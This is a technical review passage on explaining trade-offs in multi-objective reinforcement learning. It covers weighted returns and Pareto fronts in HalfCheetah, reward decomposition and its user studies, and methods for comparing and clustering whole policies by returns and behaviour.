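# Attributing trade-offs in multi-objective reinforcement learning to behaviours and reward components

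## What is a trade-off in multi-objective reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives several rewards at once, such as one for moving fast and another for saving energy. It usually cannot maximise both, so it makes a trade-off, giving up some of one for more of the other. An explanation of the agent has to cover this trade-off as well as its individual actions.

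A common test case is HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that runs along a line in the physics simulator MuJoCo. At every time step the agent receives the robot's *state*. In the version distributed with *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Felten, Alegre and colleagues, 2023), the state consists of 17 numbers for the position, angles and velocities of the robot's parts. The agent then outputs an *action*, six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at the joints. The *policy* is the rule, often partly random, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and training adjusts this rule. After each action the simulator issues a *reward*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the simulation. Many definitions shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but published returns for HalfCheetah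 are often plain sums.

### Several rewards, kept apart

In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward is a single number, so an engineer who wants a fast and energy-efficient robot has to combine both goals in one formula, train the agent, look at the result and adjust the formula. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls this a semi-blind process and objects that it leaves the engineer to guess someone else's preferences. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is instead a vector, a list with one entry for each objective (also called a reward component), so a policy has one return per objective.

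Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, give the formulas for their version of HalfCheetah. If v is the robot's forward speed and a₁ to a₆ are the six torques, then at each step

speed reward = min(4, v) + 1

energy reward = 5 − (a₁² + … + a₆²)

An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so neither return can exceed 2,500. A robot that lies still gets the full 2,500 for energy and about 500 for speed. Running faster than 4 earns no extra reward because whoever wrote the formula chose that cap, which isn't a physical limit.

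### Weights, rates and the front

To choose between policies with different returns, someone has to decide how much each objective counts. People usually express this with a pair of *preference weights* (w1, w2), non-negative numbers that sum to one. The *weighted return* is w1 times the first return plus w2 times the second. In an invented HalfCheetah example with three policies, A walks carefully, B runs at a steady pace and C sprints.

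| Policy | Speed return | Energy return | Weighted return at (0.25, 0.75) | at (0.5, 0.5) | at (0.75, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2,400 | **2,050** | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| B | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | **2,000** | 2,000 |
| C | 2,400 | 1,500 | 1,725 | 1,950 | **2,175** |

The *trade-off rate* between two policies is the amount of one return given up per unit gained of the other. Moving from A to B gives up 400 units of energy return and gains 1,000 units of speed return, a rate of 0.4. Moving from B to C gives up 500 and gains 400, a rate of 1.25. The rate rises as the robot gets faster, so no single rate describes the task's trade-off.

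Given these rates, moving from A to B increases the weighted sum when w1/w2 exceeds 0.4, or w1 is above roughly 0.29. Moving from B to C increases it when w1/w2 exceeds 1.25, or w1 is above roughly 0.56. Raising w1 from 0.30 to 0.55 therefore leaves B as the best choice, but raising it another hundredth changes the choice to C, which uses 500 more units of energy. Hayes and colleagues warn that the relation between weights and outcomes may be non-linear, so doubling the weight on an objective need not double what the agent achieves on it. A weight also applies to one *unit* of a return, so (0.5, 0.5) expresses equal concern for speed and energy only if a unit of each is worth the same to the user.

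One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. None of the three policies dominates another. The *Pareto front* is the set of return vectors that no policy dominates, so improving one objective from there means worsening another. If A, B and C are on the front, choosing the best one requires weights or some other rule.

However, varying the weights does not always find every policy on the front. Suppose a policy E has returns of 1,500 and 2,100. None of A, B and C dominates it, yet at every setting of the weights either A or B has a higher weighted return. An agent that tosses a coin before each episode and then follows A or B would average 1,500 and 2,200, which beats E. So whether E belongs to the front depends on whether such mixtures are allowed. Sometimes they should not be allowed. Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would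 probably object to a random choice of medicine.

Published returns show the same pattern as the invented ones. In *TREX*, a framework for explaining multi-objective agents, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) ran a trained HalfCheetah agent under several preference weights. With weights of 0.25 on speed and 0.75 on energy, its returns were 1,033 for speed and 2,417 for energy. With the weights swapped, they were 2,442 and 1,741. Moving from the first setting to the second loses about 0.48 units of energy return for each unit of speed return gained. By Zhu and colleagues' formulas, assuming full 500-step episodes, the average speed rises from about 1.1 to 3.9, just under the cap, and the torque penalty grows roughly ninefold.

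The constant in the energy reward also matters for any method that works in percentages. Felten and colleagues define the reward as minus the sum of squared torques, without the constant 5, which lowers every energy return by 2,500 over 500 steps. The robot's movements are identical, and the trade-off rate between A and B is still 0.4. But with the constant, the energy return falls by 17 per cent, from 2,400 to 2,000, while without it the return goes from −100 to −500, which is five times as bad.

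### Where a trade-off comes from

Some of the trade-off comes from the environment. Running takes torque, which reduces the energy reward. If no policy can do better than B on both objectives, further training will not remove the choice between A and B. How much the objectives conflict varies from task to task. In MO-Ant, a four-legged robot earns one reward for distance along the x-axis and another for distance along the y-axis, and it can earn a good deal of both by running diagonally. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) measures the degree of conflict between objectives because it determines how sharply the best policy changes when the weights change.

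The weights then determine a point on the front. People choose the weights and can change them while the environment stays the same. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose owner prefers speed when energy is plentiful and saving energy when it runs short. If the robot is slow under weights of 0.25 for speed and 0.75 for saving energy, the owner's preference is a large part of the explanation.

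Poor training can produce something that only looks like a trade-off. Suppose a fourth policy, D, has returns of 1,700 for speed and 1,900 for energy. Compared with A, D gains 700 in speed return and loses 500 in energy return, or 0.71 units of energy return per unit of speed return. An observer who saw only A and D would think this a reasonable trade-off. But B's speed return is 300 higher than D's and its energy return is 100 higher, so D lies below the front and uses some energy without any benefit. Zhu and colleagues deliberately produced such policies for their "amateur" data by taking well-trained policies and randomly disturbing the actions with a probability of 65 per cent. The undisturbed episodes typically dominated the disturbed ones.

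In practice it is hard to tell these apart from the returns alone, because for many problems nobody knows the true front. Researchers instead compare a policy with the best ones anyone has found so far. A claim that the environment imposes a trade-off is therefore provisional, since someone could later train a better policy and find that part of the sacrifice was unnecessary.

### Learning from recorded episodes

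Much of the work on explaining trade-offs uses agents trained *offline*. These agents learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes, each a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and never act in the environment during training. This is safer and cheaper than trial and error on a real machine, but the agent cannot try an action to see what happens.

The simplest way to use recordings is to imitate them. In *behavioural cloning*, a neural network learns to output the action that the recorded expert took in each state. With several objectives, the network also needs the weights on those objectives as an input. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of this using hypervolume, the size of the region of possible returns that a set of policies dominates. On expert HalfCheetah recordings, cloning reached 5.54 million with the weights and 1.53 million without them, compared with 5.79 million for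 the experts themselves. Without the weights, a network can tell a recording of a careful walk from one of a sprint only by the states in it.

A *decision transformer* adds a target return to cloning. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, took the kind of network that predicts the next word in a text and trained it to predict the next action from the preceding states and actions and the return still to come in the episode. At run time the user sets the target return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. On HalfCheetah recordings from one mediocre policy, the decision transformer did no better than cloning, scoring 42.6 against 43.1 on a scale where 100 is expert level. On recordings collected while an agent was still learning, which vary widely in quality, the decision transformer scored 36.6 and cloning 4.3. The target lets the network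 distinguish good episodes from bad ones.

It does less well at trajectory stitching, which means joining the good parts of different episodes into one that is better than any of them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as the central limitation of the approach.

For several objectives, Zhu and colleagues give the network the preference weights and one target return per objective. If a user asks for 2,500 on both speed and energy, a combination that no recording contains and no policy can achieve, the network's behaviour becomes unpredictable. Zhu and colleagues therefore learn from the data which pairs of returns go with which weights, and ask only for those pairs. Rajapakse and colleagues use a decision transformer of this type as the expert whose behaviour they set out to explain.

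### Three questions under one name

"Attributing a trade-off" can mean asking which reward component favoured a particular action. For example, if a robot pushes off hard with its hind leg, we might ask whether the expected gain in speed outweighed the expected loss of energy, and by how much. One method for this is reward decomposition, which estimates the future return from each reward component separately for every available action.

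Someone may have a policy with a return of 2,000 on each of two objectives and want to know which behaviour, or which part of the training data, produced those returns. Rajapakse and colleagues describe the trade-off in HalfCheetah as one between long leaps, which are faster but use more energy, and short strides, which are slower but save energy. Their Reward Attribution Score rates a kind of behaviour by how much the balance between two returns changes when a policy is trained without examples of that behaviour.

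A user who has to pick one of A, B and C needs to know how the policies on the front differ. The table gives their returns, but it doesn't show whether C has the same gait as B, only quicker, or moves in a different way, such as leaping where B trots. This may determine whether anyone wants to use C on a real machine.

It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. A policy may well favour a leap at a given moment because of the expected speed reward, but that does not mean leaps account for its speed return. A policy that had never seen a leap might have learned quick short strides and run just as fast.

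Most explanation methods for reinforcement learning assume a single reward. Rosero (2025), in *Explainable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, finds that they give no insight into how an agent manages its trade-offs. Applying such a method to the weighted return produces an explanation, but not one that separates the objectives. For example, with w1 at 2/7 and w2 at 5/7, policies A and B both have a weighted return of exactly 2,000. A method that used only that number would find no difference between them, even though one robot walks and the other moves far faster at five times the torque cost.

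Hayes and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that has broken a vase. Asked why it did not swerve, an agent with a single reward could answer only that swerving would have lowered the expected value by 3.451. An agent with separate objectives could tell its owner that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but would have raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner could then dispute that estimate, or accept it and reply that the dog would not have minded.

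## How is a single decision divided among reward components?

An agent can tell the owner of the broken vase what swerving would have risked only if it forecasts each objective separately. *Reward decomposition* produces these forecasts and compares them across actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts ten works that explain an action by the reward the agent expects from it, and reward decomposition is the main technique among them.

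### Splitting the value of an action

Many agents choose actions by their *action value*, Q(s, a), which is the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. A reward that arrives h steps later is usually multiplied by γ^h, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An agent that compares two actions with values of −34 and −39 will take the first, but the two values don't show why it is better.

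Suppose the reward at every step is a weighted sum of m components, R = w₁R₁ + … + wₘRₘ. The return over an episode is then the same weighted sum of the component returns, because the order of addition makes no difference. The average of a sum also equals the sum of the averages, so averaging over all possible futures leaves the structure intact:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected return from component i alone. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer et al., 2022) gives the full proof. Every Qᵢ in the formula is defined for the policy the agent follows. So if component 1 is speed, Q₁ is the speed return expected under that policy, which may be far less than an agent trained only for speed could collect.

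### Comparing two actions

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) defines the *reward difference explanation* as the list of differences Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, b), where a is the action the agent prefers and b is a rival. Positive differences are advantages of the preferred action, and negative ones are disadvantages.

In this invented example, a delivery robot reaches a ditch and can either jump over it or walk round by a bridge. Its reward has four components, all penalties, and the values below already include the weights.

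| Component | Jump | Bridge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −11 | −20 | +9 |
| Energy | −8 | −14 | +6 |
| Collisions | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Falls | −14 | −2 | −12 |
| Total | −34 | −39 | +5 |

The robot jumps because the advantages total 17 and the only disadvantage is 12. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a real case of the same form, with two components. An agent playing the Atari game Gopher preferred moving left to moving left while firing. Moving left was ahead by 0.396 on the reward tied to the gopher and behind by 0.047 on the reward tied to the ground.

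Taking the difference between two actions' values removes any constant in the reward, provided both actions lead to episodes of equal length. The constant 5 in Zhu and colleagues' energy reward, which greatly affected the percentages, then cancels. It doesn't cancel if one action risks ending the episode early, because a shorter episode includes the constant fewer times.

The table also shows that the robot would choose the bridge if the owner multiplied the weight on falls by more than 17/12, or about 1.42. This holds only for a single decision, with the robot otherwise keeping its present policy. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that component values do not predict what an agent would achieve after retraining with new weights. A retrained robot might, for example, learn to jump more carefully.

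With ten components the list of differences becomes hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It has a positive and a negative part:

- Let d be the total size of the disadvantages. The positive part is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds d.
- Let v be the sum of that set without its smallest member. The negative part is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size exceeds v.

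For the robot, d is 12. Time alone contributes 9, which is too little, but time and energy together contribute 15, so they form the positive part. Then v is 15 − 6 = 9, and falls contribute 12, which exceeds v, so falls form the negative part. The explanation is that the savings in time and energy outweigh the added risk of falling, and that this risk is large enough to make both savings necessary. The explanation omits collisions. In general, adding advantages from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds d gives the positive part. If the preferred action is better on every component, both parts are empty.

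However, whether a component is in the set is a poor measure of its importance. If the disadvantage from falls were 8 instead of 12, time alone would outweigh it and energy would drop out of the explanation, although jumping would save as much energy as before. When there are only two objectives and they disagree, as speed and energy usually do in HalfCheetah, the minimal explanation repeats the two differences but leaves out their sizes.

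Juozapaitis and colleagues found it more useful in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently, where they split the reward into eight components. Four of these were *shaping rewards*, which designers add to guide learning, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. When they compared firing the main engine with doing nothing near the pad, the minimal explanation consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for velocity and distance, although one would expect the crash penalty to matter most there. They saw the same pattern at other decisions. An engineer who cares about safe landings would want to know that the agent's choices depend mostly on shaping rewards.

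### One policy for all components

An agent has to learn the component values from experience. After each step, the learning rule moves the estimate Qᵢ(s, a) towards a target, rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′), where rᵢ is the reward just received for component i, s′ is the new state and a′ is the action assumed to come next. The choice of a′ determines what the component values mean.

In *decomposed reward Q-learning*, a′ is the action with the highest total value across components. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each Qᵢ converges to the correct value under the optimal policy if the problem is small enough to store every state and action in a table. An older method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), uses the a′ that is best for component i alone. Each Qᵢ therefore predicts a future in which the agent acts only to maximise component i from the next step on, and the sum combines futures that cannot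 all happen.

Juozapaitis and colleagues observed the consequences in Cliffworld, a small grid with a treasure worth 15 and gold bars worth 10 among some cliffs. With HRA, the agent reached the cell directly below the treasure, moved right into a wall, and stayed there until the episode ran out. Ignoring discounting and counting one gold bar, moving up is worth 15, because it collects the treasure and ends the episode. Moving right leaves the agent in place, so the treasure estimate is still 15, since the agent could go up on the next step, and the gold estimate is 10, since it could fetch the gold instead. These add up to 25, so the agent moves right and faces the same choice again. Under the joint policy, the gold estimate for moving right is 0, because an agent that goes up next never reaches the gold. Both actions then total 15, and discounting makes it slightly better to go up at once.

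This error can make the total too high but never too low. If each component's value assumes the future actions that are best for that component, the sum of those values is at least as large as the best total that a single policy can achieve. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already reported that separate Q-learners produce behaviour that is suboptimal overall. They used the Sarsa rule instead, in which a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. This keeps the components consistent with one another, but agents take some random actions during training to explore. The resulting mistakes lower Sarsa's values, even though the finished agent no longer makes them.

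Researchers disagree about whether a single component's value means anything on its own. For plain decomposed Q-learning, the convergence theorem of Juozapaitis and colleagues establishes that it can be the correct forecast for the joint policy. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, study a more general family of algorithms that also uses the joint best action for a′. They argue that a component's value doesn't represent the expected return from that component and is meaningful only in the sum, because it doesn't solve an optimality equation of its own. Their premise is right, since the next action is not the best one for that component, but their conclusion doesn't follow for plain decomposed Q-learning.

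The theorem covers tabular learning but not neural networks. In Cliffworld, Juozapaitis and colleagues computed the exact component values and compared them with those learned by simple linear networks. The errors fell almost to zero for the joint-action method and Sarsa but stayed large for HRA.

### When there is no obvious rival action

A reward difference explanation needs a second action for comparison. A HalfCheetah agent sets six torques on a continuous scale, so it has infinitely many alternatives and most of them are uninteresting. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore ask how far the agent's action would move if one component disappeared from the reward. In principle, one would find the best policy with and without the component and measure the distance between their actions in a given state. This requires a new training run for every component, so they use an approximation they call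 *influence*:

influence of component i = λ ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖

Q₋ᵢ is the total value without component i. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a small change of action raises the value fastest, and how fast. The bars denote length, and λ is a step size. Because Q and Q₋ᵢ differ only by wᵢQᵢ, the formula reduces to λ|wᵢ| ‖∇Qᵢ‖, the weighted steepness of the component's value around the current action. Dividing this quantity by its sum over all components gives the component's *fractional influence*.

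A reward component can have a large value without influencing the decision. In HalfCheetah, the constant in the energy reward adds thousands to the return whatever the robot does, so it gives no reason to choose one torque over another.

MacGlashan and colleagues used the measure to diagnose a two-legged robot learning to cross obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot tended to stand still. They suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration, so they trained new agents while raising its weight from 0.01 to 1. Over ten trials, these agents progressed faster early in training than agents with a constant weight. This is better evidence than a plausible plot because the diagnosis led to a prediction that could have failed.

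The approximation has a weakness for fully trained agents, which choose the action with the highest total value. Small changes to that action no longer help, so the components' weighted gradients cancel. With two components, these gradients are equal and opposite, so each component has a fractional influence of exactly one half.

For a single torque a with a speed value of −4(a − 1)² and an energy value of −a², the total is highest at a = 0.8, where the two gradients are 1.6 and −1.6. Removing the speed component would shift the best torque to 0, a change of 0.8, while removing the energy component would shift it to 1, a change of only 0.2. Measured by these changes, speed matters four times as much as energy, but the gradient formula gives them equal shares. With more components, the formula still can't give any of them a share above one half at a point where the gradients sum to zero.

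The cancellation doesn't occur when the best torque is at the edge of its permitted range, or while the agent is still improving. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm also adds a bonus for random behaviour, which acts as another component. Still, for an agent with two objectives, an even split of influence may mean only that training has finished.

### When the reward arrives

Component values combine rewards from the next step with rewards from a hundred steps later. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, separate them. If O_h(s, a) is the expected reward h steps after the action, then

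Q(s, a) = O₀ + γO₁ + γ²O₂ + …

Each term can be a weighted sum over reward components, which gives one number for each component at each step. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) also splits the forecast by time, but leaves combining this with a split by component to future work.

The list must end after a finite number of steps, H. Ruggeri and colleagues show that, with rewards between −1 and 1, this omits at most γ^H/(1 − γ) of the value. For γ = 0.99 and H = 100, that is about 37 out of a largest possible value of 100, so a slowly discounted task needs a long horizon.

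One test of the method used a simulated taxi with limited fuel. The taxi receives a reward of 10 for picking up a passenger and 20 for the drop-off, and loses 1 for each move and 100 if it runs out of fuel. Each move has a one-in-ten chance of meeting traffic, which burns fuel without moving the taxi. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast put the pickup at steps 4 to 5 and the drop-off at about steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it put a visit to the petrol station first and the drop-off between steps 23 and 29. A single action value would not have shown this difference between the plans.

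In another state, Ruggeri and colleagues compared the preferred move south with a move east. Going south led to an early drop-off but a roughly even chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east meant refuelling first, but the expected penalty for running out of fuel was about as large as for going south. The preference for south came from the earlier income and the shorter route. Someone who saw only that the taxi skipped the petrol station might have concluded that it gave too little weight to running out of fuel.

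The forecasts were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001 for the probability of every event, but some individual errors were large. For drop-offs, the largest error was about 0.12 for actions the policy chose and 0.44 for actions it rejected. For ordinary moves, the largest errors were 0.28 and 0.78. These errors matter even though the average errors are small, because an explanation that compares two actions relies on the forecast for the rejected one.

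*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits expected reward by component and time for an agent trained on a single reward number. The agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and the reward penalises wrong water levels in the two lower tanks and abrupt changes in pump voltage. A language model picks an explanation tool to suit the user's typed question. For questions about expected results, another language model rewrites the reward code to return each component separately, and a simulator plays out what follows the action. In one example, the agent first reduced the error in the second tank and later reduced both errors together.

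This avoids retraining the agent, but it requires the reward code and a simulator. It also follows one probable future instead of averaging over many. Kim and colleagues took this idea from an earlier method, which Ruggeri and colleagues criticise because it can miss much of what may happen in a random environment. For example, if a taxi trip has a 40 per cent chance of an empty tank, the explanation could show no penalty.

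Kim and colleagues report that, with GPT-4.1, the program matched about 97 per cent of 90 test questions to the right tool. That figure doesn't measure whether the explanations were correct. The researchers judged that only by discussing examples.

### Do the explanations help people?

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward decomposition on 124 people, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it made 14 decisions and had to attack one of four objects each time. One group saw only the game. A second also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values. A third saw the game with reward bars, one per component for every available action, and a fourth saw it with both maps and bars.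 All participants predicted the agent's move before each decision and described at the end how it made its choices.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who did not, and found a significant difference (p = 0.012). The effect of saliency maps fell just short of significance (p = 0.086). Because the reward-bar group included people who also saw saliency maps, this is weak evidence that reward bars are enough by themselves.

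No group got better at predicting the agent's choices over the session, and every group did worse than random guessing at decisions where the agent's choice was counter-intuitive. At three of the 14 decisions, the people with both explanations were the least accurate and those with neither were the most accurate. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

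The reward bars did help some people find a flaw. The agent's values included heavy penalties for damaging its own side, even when the action was an attack on an enemy, although the trained agent seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues traced these penalties to training with Sarsa, during which random exploration had sometimes hit friendly units. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent was too pessimistic.

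Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested people's understanding of trade-offs more directly. They trained agents with different priorities and asked online participants which of two reward components each agent valued more, or whether it was indifferent. After screening, 127 people took part in a study using a highway driving simulation and 159 in one using Pacman. Some participants saw reward bars for selected states and others saw short videos. The researchers picked the states either at random or with a method that finds those where the choice of action matters most.

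In both studies, participants who saw reward bars identified the agent's priorities significantly more often than those who did not. Showing important moments rather than random ones helped participants who watched videos of Pacman, but not those who watched videos of highway driving. For a driving agent whose reward was 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, participants who saw reward bars at important moments were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for reward bars at random moments and 18 to 26 per cent for videos. Participants' confidence and satisfaction did not rise with accuracy.

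There are reasons to discount these gains. Septon and colleagues themselves suggest that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well, because participants asked to name the more important component could often look for the taller bar. In the Pacman study, they also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' action values, which the bars display.

Their agents also used HRA, so the bars show the numbers that the agent adds up to choose an action. Readers can reasonably infer the agent's priorities from these numbers, but not its expected returns, because the numbers can mispredict the reward it will collect. Neither user study tested whether the explanations help people choose better weights.

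### Where the split breaks down

Someone has to know the reward components and decide how to separate them. If the delivery robot's engineer had merged time and energy into "running costs", the table would show a single advantage of 15, which alone outweighs the risk of falling. The robot would behave the same way, but the minimal explanation would be shorter. The components can be complicated functions of the state, such as the capped speed reward in HalfCheetah, as long as the total reward is their weighted sum.

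The derivation fails when the user's satisfaction is not a weighted sum of returns. Suppose a user cares only about the worse of two returns, and an action leads with equal probability to returns of 10 and 0 or of 0 and 10. Each component value is correctly 5, the average of 10 and 0, so taking the worse of the two values gives 5. But the worse return is 0 in both outcomes, so the user always gets 0. Ruggeri and colleagues also need this linearity assumption for their combined split by time and component.

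Even with an additive reward, the component values are predictions and may be wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive values in Lunar Lander for components that can only be penalties. They traced the problem to Adam, a common algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters, which produced small positive errors early in training that later updates amplified. The wrong sign revealed this error. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest a more general check, comparing each component's predicted return with the return the agent goes on to collect. In their version of Lunar Lander, this check showed that predictions of the landing reward stopped changing after touchdown. The agent's input did not include how long it had been at rest, and adding that information improved the predictions. The check works only for actions the agent takes, so testing the prediction for a rejected action requires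 a simulator or a deliberate experiment.

Finally, some agents have no action values to split. For example, the decision transformer that Rajapakse and colleagues set out to explain outputs its actions directly. Simulations could still estimate the speed and energy returns that follow each possible action. Those estimates would describe the consequences of an action such as a leap, but the network does not use them to choose it.

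## How are whole policies and their trade-offs compared?

Reward decomposition compares two actions while the agent otherwise keeps its present policy. Someone choosing between whole policies has to compare everything the agent does under each one, and in practice there are many policies to compare. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, trained 80 policies for HalfCheetah, none of which dominated another. For Hopper, a one-legged robot task with three objectives, they had 160. Hardly anyone would watch videos of all of them, so researchers look for ways to shorten the list or to explain one policy by comparing it with its nearest alternatives.

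### Similar returns, different behaviour

Grouping similar policies and showing the user one from each group can shorten the list. If the grouping uses only the returns, a cautious driver and a bold one may end up in the same group because they are equally fast. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes each policy in two ways, by its average returns and by a summary of its behaviour.

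To build the summary, they run the policy 50 times and apply an existing method called Highlights, which scores each visited state by the gap between its best and worst action values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The gap between the actions' returns is small on an empty road, where all actions lead to about the same return, and large close behind a slow lorry. The five highest-scoring states summarise the policy. In a motorway simulation, where a state consists of five numbers for each of five nearby vehicles, the summary is a table of 125 numbers. The distance between two policies' summaries is the square root of the summed squared differences between matching entries, and the distance between their returns is calculated the same way.

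This summary is crude because it records which states matter to a policy but not what the policy does in them. The formula compares states by their position in the list, so the same five states in a different order would count as different behaviour. Mone and colleagues also point out that the method needs action values and is very sensitive to design choices.

Osika and colleagues group the policies using *Pareto-Set Analysis* (PAN), which Ulrich published in 2013 for one-off optimisation problems. PAN measures the quality of a clustering by the average *silhouette* of its policies. A policy's silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the others in its cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. For example, if a = 2 and b = 8, the silhouette is 0.75. A negative value means that the policy is closer to another cluster than to its own.

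PAN computes this average once from the returns and once from the behaviour summaries. A clustering can score well on one average and badly on the other, so choosing clusters is also a problem with two objectives. PAN starts with random clusterings, repeatedly merges, splits and recombines them, and keeps those with the best combinations of the two scores. The user gets a range of clusterings, from ones that group policies mainly by returns to ones that group them mainly by behaviour.

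Osika and colleagues compared PAN with k-medoids, a standard algorithm that builds each cluster around one representative member, the medoid. They ran k-medoids separately on the returns and on the behaviour summaries, for every possible number of clusters. They scored the resulting clusterings by their hypervolume, which can be at most 4.

| Environment | PAN | k-medoids |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1.73 | 1.66 |
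| Reacher | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| Minecart | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.45 | 1.75 |

(The description of the experiments lists Mountain Car as the fourth environment, but the results are for Lunar Lander.) Only the last row shows a large difference. The comparison also favours PAN, which selects clusterings by hypervolume and had its settings tuned for each environment, whereas k-medoids does not search for a compromise between the two spaces. PAN starts at random, but the results include no measure of variation between runs, so gaps of 0.04 or 0.07 may mean little.

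In Osika and colleagues' highway example, a car earns separate rewards for speed, avoiding collisions and keeping to the right. They trained policies under 1,000 weight settings and had 12 left after discarding the dominated ones. All 12 avoided collisions well, so the remaining trade-off was between speed and keeping to the right. They then clustered the policies by returns alone and by behaviour alone. The two groupings mostly agreed about as much as chance would predict, with an adjusted Rand index close to 0 (identical groupings score 1).

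That result alone doesn't prove that policies with similar returns behave differently, since a poor summary of behaviour would also produce chance agreement. The videos are better evidence. Of three fast policies with similar returns, two overtook quickly and flexibly, while the third kept a long distance from the car in front and overtook cautiously.

Even so, PAN's compromise clustering put all three in the same cluster. Osika and colleagues suggest showing non-technical users only a representative policy from each cluster, such as the medoid. A user who saw one of the two bold drivers would not learn that a cautious policy was available at almost the same speed. Osika and colleagues did not test the method on users, and they call user studies a critical next step.

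Mone and colleagues flag pairs of policies with similar returns but different behaviour, without grouping the policies. They record 50 episodes of each policy and use a neural network called an encoder to compress each episode's states and actions into three numbers, so that similar episodes get similar numbers. They represent each policy by the average of these numbers over its 50 episodes. The method doesn't use action values, so it also works for agents that don't have them.

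They then find each policy's two nearest neighbours by returns and its two nearest by behaviour. The *continuity* score falls when neighbours by returns are far apart in behaviour, and the *trustworthiness* score falls when neighbours by behaviour are far apart in returns. Both scores are 1 if the neighbours match exactly and about 0.5 if the rankings by returns and by behaviour are unrelated.

Mone and colleagues checked the scores on a case with a known answer, a game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against travel time. When they placed treasures on both sides of the start, policies with neighbouring returns often went in opposite directions, and trustworthiness was 0.51 and continuity 0.47. When the treasures lay along a single curve, trustworthiness was 0.99 and continuity 1.00.

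HalfCheetah scored 0.991 on both, so policies with neighbouring returns usually move alike. This fits a gradual change from walking to sprinting along the front, but the two ends may still use different gaits. Hopper's averages were also high, at 0.945 and 0.951, but some policies with similar returns moved very differently. For example, one lunged forward with its torso, using large torques, while another stayed upright and used smaller, smoother ones.

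For HalfCheetah, even the pair of policies that Mone and colleagues chose to inspect looked much the same to a human observer. The encoder may have exaggerated the difference. In the single-curve submarine game, all consecutive policies should be equally far apart in behaviour, but the encoder's distances between them varied from 0.2 to 0.55. The distances between consecutive HalfCheetah policies ranged only from 0 to about 0.3.

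Whether a difference matters depends on things the returns don't measure. If the waters on the left are off limits, the submarine's owner will care which way it goes. Finding such a pair of policies may lead the owner to add an objective that nobody had thought of.

### The cost of doing better on one objective

Often the user has one policy and wants to know why the agent did not choose a faster or safer one. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, answer this by computing the rival. Their agent is a *planner*, which calculates its policy from a model of the environment that includes the probability of each action's outcomes. The objectives here are costs, so lower is better. The procedure has four steps:

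1. The planner finds the policy with the lowest weighted sum of expected costs.
2. It picks one objective, such as travel time, and sets a target below the current value.
3. It solves the problem again with this target as a limit, now minimising mainly the other costs.
4. It reports how much the new policy would gain on the chosen objective and lose on the others, and states that the gain is not worth the loss.

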